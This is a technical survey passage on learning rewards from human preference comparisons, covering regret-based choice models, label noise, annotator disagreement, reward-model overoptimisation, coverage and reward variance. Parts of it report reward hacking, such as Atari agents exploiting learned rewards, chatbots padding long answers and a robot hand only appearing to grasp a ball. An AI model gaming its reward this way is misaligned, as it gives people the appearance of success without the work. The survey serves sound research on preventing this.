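Shorter clips would leave fewer steps to choose among. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tentatively attributes the noise in its results to comparing whole trajectories. However, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) found that in small grid worlds the standard formula tended to produce better policies as clips grew from 1 step to 20, probably because each label then covered more of the task.

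### Judging outcomes or judging decisions

A clip's partial return is the sum of the rewards within it. Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per move and is five moves from its destination. In one clip it drives two squares towards the destination, and in another it drives two squares away from it. Both partial returns are −2, so the standard formula predicts that people will choose between the clips at random, but most people would presumably prefer the first.

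Knox and colleagues propose that people judge regret instead. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward the agent can still collect from state $s$ if it acts optimally. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big]$$

The van starts at −5. Driving towards the destination leaves it at −3, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Driving away leaves it at −7, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The probability of a choice again comes from the logistic function:

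$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A)\big)$$

This gives the first clip a 98% chance of winning. When outcomes depend on luck, the regret of an action is the expected total reward of the best available action minus that of the action taken. Buying a lottery ticket then counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

Knox and colleagues prove that if people judge by regret, unlimited comparisons of all possible clips are enough to learn a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. The best-fitting reward must reproduce every choice probability, so ordering the clips by regret gives the same result under it as under the true reward. A clip's regret is 0 if every action in it is optimal and positive otherwise. The clips with the lowest regret therefore contain all the optimal actions and no others, which determines the optimal policies.

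Even when people never make mistakes, comparisons based on regret show whether a gamble is worth taking. People who judge by regret prefer both outcomes of a worthwhile gamble to a safe option, and the safe option to both outcomes of a bad gamble. Error-free comparisons based on partial return only rank the outcomes, and as Wang and colleagues explained, such a ranking does not show whether the gamble is worth taking.

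To find out how people choose, Knox and colleagues recruited workers online, taught them the rules of a delivery game and asked them to choose between pairs of three-move clips. Players gained 50 points for reaching the destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep and lost 1 or 2 for most moves. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 labels from 50 people. The model based on partial return had an average loss of 0.62 on these labels and the model based on regret had 0.57, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the models gave people's answers a typical probability of 54% and 57%, respectively. The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well.

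The policies differed far more. With the 1,437 labels from the first stage of the study, the partial-return model scored −12.7 and the regret model scored 0.999, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is an optimal one. The first-stage clips never showed a delivery ending before the last move, so the comparisons did not determine the constant in the per-step reward. If that constant is too high, the van gains points by driving around forever. Knox and colleagues confirmed this cause by removing only the pairs with early endings from the full dataset, which produced the same two scores.

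So this result does not show that partial return always fails this badly. When the early endings were included and the reward after an ending was fixed at 0, both models always produced near-optimal policies with about 180 labels or more. With 18 to 90 labels, the regret model did so more often. But Knox and colleagues found no significant difference between the two models when they tried the learned rewards on 100 other maps.

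The regret model also takes more computation to fit, because the regret of a clip depends on the best possible behaviour under the reward being learned, which changes with every update. Knox and colleagues approximated regret using a set of policies prepared in advance, which would be harder to do in complex tasks.

### What people assume about the agent

The regret model assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour and expect the agent to continue optimally after the clip ends. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) question this with the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A perfect driver should take the short road. But if the trained policy steers imperfectly, a person who prefers the short road may teach it to take that road, and it may then drive off the cliff.

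Dandekar and colleagues argue that people should instead judge clips by what the agent will be able to do after training. With unlimited, error-free labels and a policy that can represent any behaviour, this is equivalent to assuming that the agent will act optimally. With few labels, the trained policy will usually be worse than optimal, so that assumption is riskier. In their human study, changing what people believed about the agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences.

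Other models of choice relax the assumption. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) adds the person's belief about the final state's value, which may be wrong, to the partial return. The model in *SP3O* (2026) lies between partial return and regret. People may also care about things the reward omits. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes comparisons in which the total rewards were on the screen, yet most labellers preferred the lower-scoring clip because the other looked clumsy or indirect.

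### Mistaking advantage for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) argues that if people judge by regret, the standard loss often works because it learns the optimal advantage function instead of the reward. An action's optimal advantage is its regret with the sign reversed, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. In the delivery example, the true reward is −1 for every move, but the optimal advantage is 0 for a move towards the destination and −2 for a move away. A reward model fitted to regret-based answers learns these advantages, and the developer then uses them as rewards.

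Using exact advantages as rewards does no harm. The best action in each state earns 0 and no action earns more, so the best total from every state is 0. The agent can therefore find the best action by comparing immediate rewards alone, which can speed up learning because it doesn't have to wait for distant consequences. In 100 small grid worlds, policies trained on advantages learned from 100,000 simulated labels improved faster than policies trained on the true reward.

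With few labels, the estimates contain errors, and adding the same number to every move's reward still doesn't change the predictions. If we add 1.5, a move towards the destination earns 1.5 and a move away earns −0.5. The van can then drive back and forth, gaining 1 point per round trip without ever arriving. If every such loop loses points, the policy learns to end the episode, even in tasks where it should keep going.

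Knox and colleagues compared this use of the advantage with choosing the action that has the highest learned advantage, a choice the constant doesn't affect. The two approaches performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the total reward of the best loop correctly predicted the better approach in 73 of those 75. Adding steps with zero reward after an episode ends brings the highest reward in each state closer to 0, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

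Language models mostly avoid this problem when developers treat each response as a complete episode during training. The policy should then favour the highest-scoring response to the prompt, whether the score is a reward or an advantage. The difference between the two matters again if developers add up scores over a long conversation.

### Getting people to answer as the model assumes

Developers can try to change how people answer instead of changing the model to fit people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with the delivery game. They kept the rules and rewards the same and tried to move people's answers towards either partial return or regret.

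| Intervention | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number for each clip | 39–43 | Closer fit | Closer fit |
| Teach people to calculate the number | 10 | Closer fit, worse policies | Closer fit |
| Teach it in one game, test in another | 10 | Closer fit | No clear change |
| Change the question | 9 | Slightly closer fit | No significant change |

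Showing people the numbers requires knowing the true reward, so it only demonstrates that people can be influenced. Teaching is more practical, but regret is tiring to calculate, which may explain why teaching regret didn't carry over to a new game about a spaceship. Even in that game, regret fitted untrained people's answers better than partial return fitted the answers of people taught partial return.

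Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to elicit preferences based on partial return, or with "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to elicit preferences based on regret. In a version of the game with random teleportation, they also tried "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They meant this wording to draw attention to a clip's result, including the effect of luck, but the only significant change in preferences was towards regret.

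Answers that fit the assumed formula more closely don't guarantee a better policy. People taught partial return gave such answers, but the answers also left the constant undetermined, and the resulting policies got worse. In the other rows of the table, policies improved even where people's answers had not measurably changed. Those improvements are weak evidence because most groups had about ten people.

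### Wrong labels

Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels are flipped at random. If people would choose A with probability $p$, the data show A winning with probability

$$p' = \tfrac12 + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\big(p - \tfrac12\big)$$

The flips multiply the distance from an even split by $1 - 2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of labels flipped. Measuring this smaller distance equally well takes roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels, which is 1.6 times as many with 10% wrong, 4 times with 25% and 25 times with 40%, while at 50% the labels contain no information.

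Wrong labels do more harm in small datasets because there are fewer correct labels to outweigh them. Suppose several comparisons test the same preference, such as whether the spoon should be closer to the mouth, and each label has a 20% chance of being wrong. The majority is wrong 20% of the time with one label, 6% with five and 0.04% with 25. If nothing else in the data is relevant to a pair, a flexible reward model can assign as high a probability to a wrong label as to a right one.

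Results with large datasets are consistent with this. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports training on 300,000 comparisons after noise had changed 33.6% of the labels. Performance followed much the same trend as with clean labels, but the theory predicts that trend only with more comparisons, presumably because the errors need to average out.

In robotics, where datasets are smaller, label errors can ruin training. *TREND* (2025) reports that PEBBLE failed completely when 40% of labels were wrong. Training three reward models, each on labels that another fitted well, raised the success rate to about 40%. In the same experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older vision-language model, came close to this 40% error rate, getting 36.4% of its labels wrong. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) puts realistic disagreement between human labellers at around 25%.

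The kind of labeling error matters as well as the number of errors. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), flipping about 25% of labels at random cut a simulated lunar lander's average score from 262 to 70. When a similar share of errors occurred only between nearly equal options, the score was 258. With errors caused by a tendency to choose by position, it was 250. Adding a critic, a network that estimates long-run results, kept the score at 259 with random flips.

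Language-model reward models appear more robust. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports 80% accuracy on the RewardBench test when a quarter of the training labels were random, 76% when half were, and 53% when all were. Some random labels are right by chance, so making half the labels random makes fewer than half of them wrong. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) also found that accuracy held up well when labels were flipped, but the predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. The gaps between the scores shrank even though the models still ranked responses correctly, so accuracy alone understates the effect on the reward.

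More labels don't always help. When Tien and colleagues added noisy comparisons in their simulated tasks, performance appeared to get worse, and wrong labels together with irrelevant inputs were especially damaging. Compared with rewards learned from clean labels, those learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward on the training clips but further from it on the behaviour the policy later produced.

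If the error rate is known, developers can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a corrected loss for language models:

$$L_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{label}) - \varepsilon\,L(\text{reversed label})}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

On average, this equals the loss on clean labels. But at $\varepsilon = 0.4$ it becomes three times one loss minus twice the other, so estimates from a small dataset vary widely. The formula also assumes the same error rate for every pair, but *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts.

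Some apparent errors are not random. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels contradicted the true reward 60% of the time in one dataset of a robot hand manipulating a pen, and 55% in another. Random answers would contradict it about half the time. Unless these figures arose by chance, the labellers were probably judging something other than the sum of that reward.

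### People who want different things

When annotators disagree, the standard loss still produces a single ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the example of a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Suppose 80% of its users are well off and slightly prefer general advice (worth 1 to them) to information about grants for low-income students (worth 0). The other 20% get nothing from the general advice but value the grant information at 10. On average, the grant information is worth 2 and the general advice 0.8. But 80% of the labels favour the general advice, so the reward model scores it $\ln 4 \approx 1.4$ higher than the grant information.

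Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons of all pairs and a sufficiently flexible model, the learned scores rank responses by Borda count, the average probability of beating another response. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) gives a short derivation. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. The predicted rate rises with the response's score, so scores and win rates rank the responses in the same order.

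A small dataset may not even be enough to estimate this average. If one person labels each pair, a response's score depends partly on who happened to label it. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest learning a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. They tested this on data that combined helpfulness and harmlessness labels, and the range was wide where the two goals conflicted.

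Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, use several reward models, or "experts", to deal with conflicting annotators. A shared network first processes a clip's states and actions. Four experts then score the clip, and a small router network decides how much weight each score gets:

$$\hat R(\text{clip}) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(\text{clip})\,\hat R_k(\text{clip})$$

The weights $g_k$ add up to 1, and a penalty for uneven use keeps the model from relying on a single expert. Yuan and colleagues trained policies offline and compared PrefMoE with PrefMMT, the same network with only one expert. The locomotion and maze labels came from 100 annotators and the robot-arm labels from 10.

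| Average score | Locomotion | Maze | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 60.7 | 25.6 | 62.7 |
| PrefMMT | 77.4 | 48.6 | 73.4 |
| PrefMoE | 84.3 | 55.0 | 74.6 |

Most of PrefMoE's improvement over the standard model comes from judging the clip as a sequence, which PrefMMT also does. The extra experts helped most with the larger group of annotators. When Yuan and colleagues kept the number of locomotion labels fixed but drew them from only 10 annotators, PrefMoE's advantage over PrefMMT almost disappeared. On the robot arm, PrefMoE did worse than PrefMMT at opening a door and slightly worse than the standard model at closing a window. Annotators probably agreed on both of these tasks.

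Wrong labels also hurt PrefMoE less than PrefMMT. On the locomotion tasks, each additional 10% of flipped labels lowered PrefMoE's score by about 3.4 points, compared with 6.8 for PrefMMT. An offline version of RIME, a method that filters out suspicious labels, lost only 2.5 points but started much lower, at 67.3.

Yuan and colleagues attribute these gains to experts that specialise in different people's criteria. But the router receives only the clip, not the annotator's identity, so PrefMoE gives each clip one score even when two people disagree about the same pair. It can reduce some conflicts by applying different criteria to different kinds of behaviour, but when people want different things from the same behaviour, its score is still a compromise.

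## Errors outside the compared data and how the policy exploits them

Even when people answer exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, their answers test the reward model only on the behaviours they compared. Reinforcement learning then moves the policy towards the behaviour with the highest predicted reward. That behaviour often lies outside the compared data, where no label has corrected the reward model's mistakes.

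Suppose people compare a chatbot's 100-word responses with its 200-word responses and prefer the longer ones, which contain more detail. The true reward peaks at 400 words and then falls, because very long responses are mostly padding. A reward model that is a straight line in length can fit these comparisons perfectly and still be badly wrong about longer responses:

| Length in words | True reward | Learned reward |
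|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 200 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 400 | 2.00 | 2.75 |
| 800 | 0.00 | 5.25 |
| 1,200 | −6.00 | 7.75 |

Training changes the policy in small steps, each towards responses with a higher learned reward, so the responses get longer. The true reward also rises until they reach 400 words. After that, every step that raises the learned reward lowers the true one, which researchers call overoptimisation. It happens because of distribution shift, meaning that the responses the reward model scores no longer resemble the ones it learned from. Testing the reward model on more pairs of 100-word and 200-word responses would not reveal the problem, because it ranks all of them correctly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) also use length as an example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and mention that they had seen trained models write very long answers where a short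 one would have been better.

The reward model also scores some unfamiliar behaviours too low. These errors do less visible harm because training steers the policy away from such behaviours and towards those the model scores too high.

### Why the winner is overestimated

Choosing the highest score favours overestimates even when the errors are random. Suppose several options are all worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average 0, but the highest estimate is too high by 0.56 on average with two options, 1.54 with 10, 2.51 with 100 and 3.24 with 1,000. With $N$ options, this overestimate grows roughly as $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ when $N$ is large.

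If the options differ in true value, choosing by estimate does help, but by less than the estimates suggest. When true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, and the errors average 0, the expected true value of an option with a given estimate is

$$\text{mean} + (\text{estimate} - \text{mean}) \times \frac{\text{variance of true values}}{\text{variance of true values} + \text{variance of errors}}$$

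If the true values and the errors have equal variance, half of any apparent gain is real on average. When both variances are 1, the option with the highest estimate out of 100 looks 3.55 better than average but is actually about 1.77 better. The expected true value still rises as the estimate rises, so, as Gao and colleagues point out, this effect alone cannot explain why the true reward eventually falls.

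For the true value to fall, the reward model's errors must be larger for unfamiliar responses. Suppose 999 in 1,000 responses are familiar, and the reward model scores all of these exactly right. Their true values average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The remaining response is strange, with a true value of −5 but a score of 5. The table shows the average result when a developer draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-N sampling.

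| Responses drawn | Chance of drawing a strange one | Learned reward of the winner | True reward of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.57 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.74 | 1.79 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.35 | −1.97 |

This reward model ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly, so it would look excellent on almost any accuracy test. Unlike best-of-N, reinforcement learning changes the policy step by step, but both concentrate on whatever scores highest. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) describes a general proof of the same pattern, in which best-of-N overoptimises once $N$ is large enough if the reward model's error is fixed.

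### The early experiments

Christiano and colleagues observed this failure in 2017 when they collected all the labels at the start of training instead of throughout. The results were poor with 700 labels from a simulated teacher for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips, presumably because they showed an untrained agent losing many points and winning few.

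In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) instead froze the reward model at the end of the best run for each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The original agents had learned nine games from an expert's demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons, most of them labelled by a simulated teacher.

New agents trained with a finished reward model did not do significantly better in any game, although a finished model ought to make learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the learned reward rose sharply while the actual score collapsed.

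The comparisons had covered at most 340,000 of the first agent's 50 million steps, or less than 1%. That was enough to guide the first agent, but the second probably took a different route and reached situations where the learned reward was wrong. Timing errors also contributed. The learned reward generally matched the true one better over 1,000 steps than over 25, so in some games an agent could exploit rewards that came slightly too early or too late.

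When labelling continued during training, Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in the score but no lasting exploitation. Once an agent used a loophole often, clips of it appeared among the new queries, and the labels lowered the reward for using it. This correction depends on how common the behaviour is, because the clips were chosen at random. Labellers would probably never see a harmful behaviour that makes up one clip in 100,000, even with 6,800 comparisons.

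### When the labels themselves are the problem

Other failures in the same experiments look similar but arose because the human labellers' preferences differed from the games' scores. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labellers punished deaths, although the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. Labellers also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and some agents then got stuck repeating those movements.

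In these cases, the learned reward differed from the game's score even on the kind of clip people had labelled. More labels of the same kind would only have reinforced the difference. Labellers also made random errors on 5% to 10% of pairs, which had little effect in most games but did significant harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

With a simulated teacher, we can separate the two problems by comparing the learned and true rewards, first on the labelled clips and then on the final policy's behaviour. If they match on the clips but not on the final behaviour, the cause is distribution shift. With real people, developers have no true reward to check, but they can ask for comparisons of clips from the final policy. Adding those answers to the data should help if people reject the high-scoring clips, but it won't if they approve of behaviour that is in fact bad. As an example of such behaviour, Gao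 and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball without doing so.

### How far the policy can move

To study overoptimisation systematically, researchers need a measure of how far training has moved the policy. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the initial policy $\pi_0$ to the trained policy $\pi$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \text{average of } \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} \text{ over responses } y \text{ from } \pi$$

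The KL divergence of the trained policy from the initial policy is 0 if training has not changed the policy. If the trained policy always gives a response that the initial policy gave 1% of the time, the divergence is $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. For best-of-N sampling, it is at most $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, which is 1.4 for $N = 10$ and 5.9 for $N = 1{,}000$.

Gao and colleagues had a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human labeller. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its labels, and the larger model's score served as the true reward. They then raised the learned reward by best-of-N and by reinforcement learning. In both cases the true reward rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the curves were

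$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how fast the true reward rises at first and $\beta$ how strongly it bends down. Both depend on the reward model and on the method. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the peak comes at a KL divergence of 2.8, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 43 responses. By a KL divergence of 11, or about 180,000 responses, the whole gain is gone.

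Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between the learned reward and $\alpha$ to selection among random errors, and most of the $\beta$ term to errors on unfamiliar responses.

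More comparisons raised the true reward and reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and optimising against them achieved little. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially. The threshold is specific to this set-up, since simulated robots can learn from a few hundred comparisons or fewer. The effect of the number of comparisons on $\alpha$ and $\beta$ did not follow a clear formula, unlike the effect of the reward model's size.

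### What more comparisons buy

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes the missing formula. In its simplified model, the true values of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the true reward can rise by no more than

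$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The reason is the same arithmetic that causes the winner to be overestimated. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and, in this model, give no information about any others. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of the roughly $2pM$ compared responses that suit the prompt, and the highest of $N$ normally distributed values grows as $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$.

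The returns from extra comparisons diminish very quickly. If every response is relevant ($p = 1$), the ceiling is 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000, so 500 times as many comparisons raise it by 37%. The formula also suggests that the policy's KL divergence, $K$, should grow with $\ln(pM)$, so ten times as many comparisons justify an extra 2.3 of KL divergence. A smaller $K$ would leave possible gains unused, and a larger one would risk overoptimisation.

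The experiments used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the labeller and trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its labels. On 128 new prompts, the highest true reward reached by best-of-N followed the predicted curve closely. For the smallest model, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation and $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, which gives little reason to prefer one over the other. $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3% and $M$ explained 57.1%. For the larger models, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fit better than $\ln M$ in statistical tests.

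There are other reasons for caution. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest 1,000, and the curve reflects the effect of adding prompts as much as the effect of adding comparisons. The reward models also did well on responses they had never seen, which should be impossible under the simplified model, so a good fit does not show that the simplified model's explanation is right. Finally, the experiments used reward models to select or reweight existing responses, not to train a policy by reinforcement learning.

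The effect of a given KL divergence from the initial model can depend on the training method and the model, so a limit that is safe for one model may not be safe for another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same reward. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes runs that encouraged varied output but did not penalise distance from the initial model. At similar KL values, a model with 2.8 billion parameters overoptimised severely, while models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion did not collapse immediately.

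### Coverage

KL divergence says how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Coverage describes how well the compared behaviours represent the ones a policy produces. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, define a coefficient for how well data from a policy $\pi_{\text{data}}$ covers another policy $\pi$:

$$C = \text{average of } \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)} \text{ over prompts } x \text{ and responses } y \text{ from } \pi$$

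The best possible value of $C$ is 1, when the two policies are the same, and larger values mean worse coverage. For example, if the data policy produces three responses with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the other policy produces them with probabilities of 10%, 10% and 80%, then $C = 0.1^2/0.9 + 0.1^2/0.09 + 0.8^2/0.01 \approx 64$. Almost all of this comes from the third response, which is rare in the data.

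Guarantees for learning from $n$ fixed comparisons typically say that the learned policy falls short of $\pi$ by at most about

$$e^{2R}\,\frac{C}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $R$ is the largest possible reward and constants and logarithmic factors are left out. In the example, matching the guarantee for perfect coverage would take $64^2$, or about 4,100, times as many comparisons. The guarantee holds for any policy $\pi$, so it is enough for the data to cover one good policy.

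However, it applies only to methods that treat unfamiliar responses cautiously, which standard RLHF does not. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023), standard RLHF needs data that covers every prompt and every possible response evenly, because the policy can learn to produce any response whose reward is overestimated. Such coverage is unachievable in practice, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens.

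More labels from the same source may not help either. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that if no available reward model matches people's preferences exactly, the one that best fits the initial policy's responses is generally not the one that best fits later responses, even with unlimited data. In the chatbot example, a million more comparisons of 100-word and 200-word responses would produce the same straight line.

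Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to produce. If the current policy is ten times as likely as the initial one to give each of the two responses, the pair counts 100 times as much. This improved summaries and chatbot answers without any new labels. But the bound on the error grows in proportion to the largest weight, so a weight of 100 requires 10,000 times as many comparisons to keep the same guarantee. They therefore suggest flattening the weights, although this introduces some bias. Reweighting also can't correct errors on 800-word responses if the data contain none.

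### Comparing what the policy does now

Asking people about the current policy's responses improves coverage directly. Researchers call such data on-policy. When training penalises KL divergence, Huang and colleagues prove that a policy also covers the best possible policy better as its own performance improves:

$$C \le 1 + \kappa \times \frac{\text{shortfall from the best policy}}{\beta_{\text{KL}}}$$

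Here $\beta_{\text{KL}}$ is the strength of the penalty and $\kappa$ is a constant that depends on $R/\beta_{\text{KL}}$. Without the penalty, this may not hold, because a policy can perform almost perfectly by always giving the second-best response, and then its data never contain the best one. The bound is very loose. If $R = 1$, the factor multiplying the shortfall is about 9 when $\beta_{\text{KL}} = 1$, but nearly 5 billion when $\beta_{\text{KL}} = 0.1$, a more typical value.

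Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse how coverage changes during training. The first batch of comparisons produces a somewhat better policy, whose responses make the next batch more informative, and so on. In their model, let $C$ be a related measure of coverage, $\varepsilon$ the error that remains in the policy's parameters and $R$ an upper limit on how far those parameters can be from the best ones. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors in the first term, the numbers of comparisons needed are

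$$\text{fixed data: } \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{on-policy data: the larger of } \frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ and } C \ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}$$

With $C = 10{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this comes to a million comparisons for fixed data and about 39,000 for on-policy data. The first batch still has to contain about $C$ comparisons, so new labels do not make up for an initial policy that almost never produces a good response.

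Kim and colleagues also tested the idea with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. On a summarisation task, five rounds with new comparisons clearly beat five passes over the first round's comparisons. The repeated passes stopped helping early and eventually made the model worse. On a chat task, three rounds raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 32% to 45%, while three passes over fixed data raised it to 41%. However, the summarisation run with new comparisons had five times as many of them, so part of its advantage may come from having more labels. A reward model supplied all the labels, which is much cheaper than asking people every round.

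Gao and colleagues predicted that repeated labelling would raise the final true reward in reinforcement learning by $\beta d \ln k$ if each of $k$ rounds covers an equal part of the distance $d$ and the coefficients stay the same. The second round adds $0.69\,\beta d$, the third $0.41\,\beta d$ and the fourth $0.29\,\beta d$. Repeated labelling does not change the selection among random errors, which affects $\alpha$.

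Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a small language model. In each round, a larger reward model supplied comparisons on 1,000 instructions. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. These results roughly agree with the prediction but do not test the formula.

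Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. Old comparisons apparently remain useful after the policy has changed, perhaps because they keep the reward model giving low scores to earlier bad behaviour. When each round continued training the previous round's policy, the policy often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, even with a better reward model. Restarting each round from the initial policy was more reliable, but it discarded the training already done.

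## Why an accurate reward model can still give a weak learning signal

Fresh comparisons help a reward model rank the policy's current behaviours correctly. But a policy learns from the size of the differences between rewards, and a correct ranking doesn't determine that size. A reward model can therefore score perfectly on accuracy tests and still train the policy very slowly. Some policies also do well even though the reward contributed almost nothing.

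### Order and size

Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods. The policy produces several responses, and each update makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The further a response's reward is from the average, the larger the change.

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, A and B. It has an adjustable number for each, called a logit, and the difference between the logits determines the probability $p$ of choosing A. The slope of the expected reward with respect to A's logit is

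$$p(1-p)\,(r_A - r_B)$$

If both actions are equally likely, the slope is 0.25 times the reward gap. The table shows how many updates it takes to raise the policy's probability of choosing A from 50% to 90%, with exact slopes and a learning rate of 0.1.

| Reward gap | Ranking accuracy | Initial slope | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.25 | about 66 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.025 | about 660 |
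| 0.01 | 100% | 0.0025 | about 6,600 |

The slope also depends on how often the policy currently chooses A. If it does so only 1% of the time, a gap of 1 gives a slope of about 0.01, so even a large gap has little effect when it involves behaviour the policy rarely produces.

### Accuracy and reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this problem in language models. They define accuracy as the share of response pairs that the reward model puts in the same order as the true reward. Reward variance is the variance of the learned reward over the responses the policy gives to a prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between two such responses:

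$$\text{reward variance} = \tfrac12 \times \text{average of } \big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2$$

In the two-action example, the variance is 0.25 for a gap of 1 and 0.000025 for a gap of 0.01, while accuracy is 100% in both cases.

Their main theorem says that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of the order of

$$(\text{average reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

This applies to both the true reward and the learned one, however accurate the reward model is. When the variance is low, the slope is small and can only change slowly, so training can't quickly escape the flat region. The actual delay may be longer than this lower bound. For example, if the variance falls by a factor of 10,000, the bound rises about 22-fold, but the two-action policy takes 100 times as long.

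Two further results assume a simplified policy with a separate logit for every response. First, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily longer than training with one that gets nearly every pair wrong. The inaccurate model only has to give one good response a much higher reward than all the others, and it can rank the rest backwards. With 1,000 possible responses, such a model ranks at most 0.2% of pairs correctly, but the policy still learns the good response quickly.

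Second, the best reward model depends on the policy. Suppose responses A and B are equally good, and a reward model gives A a reward of 1 and everything else 0. The reward variance is 0.16 for a policy that produces A 20% of the time, but only about 0.0001 for a policy that produces A once in 10,000 responses. If the second policy often produces B, a reward model that favours B would be better for it.

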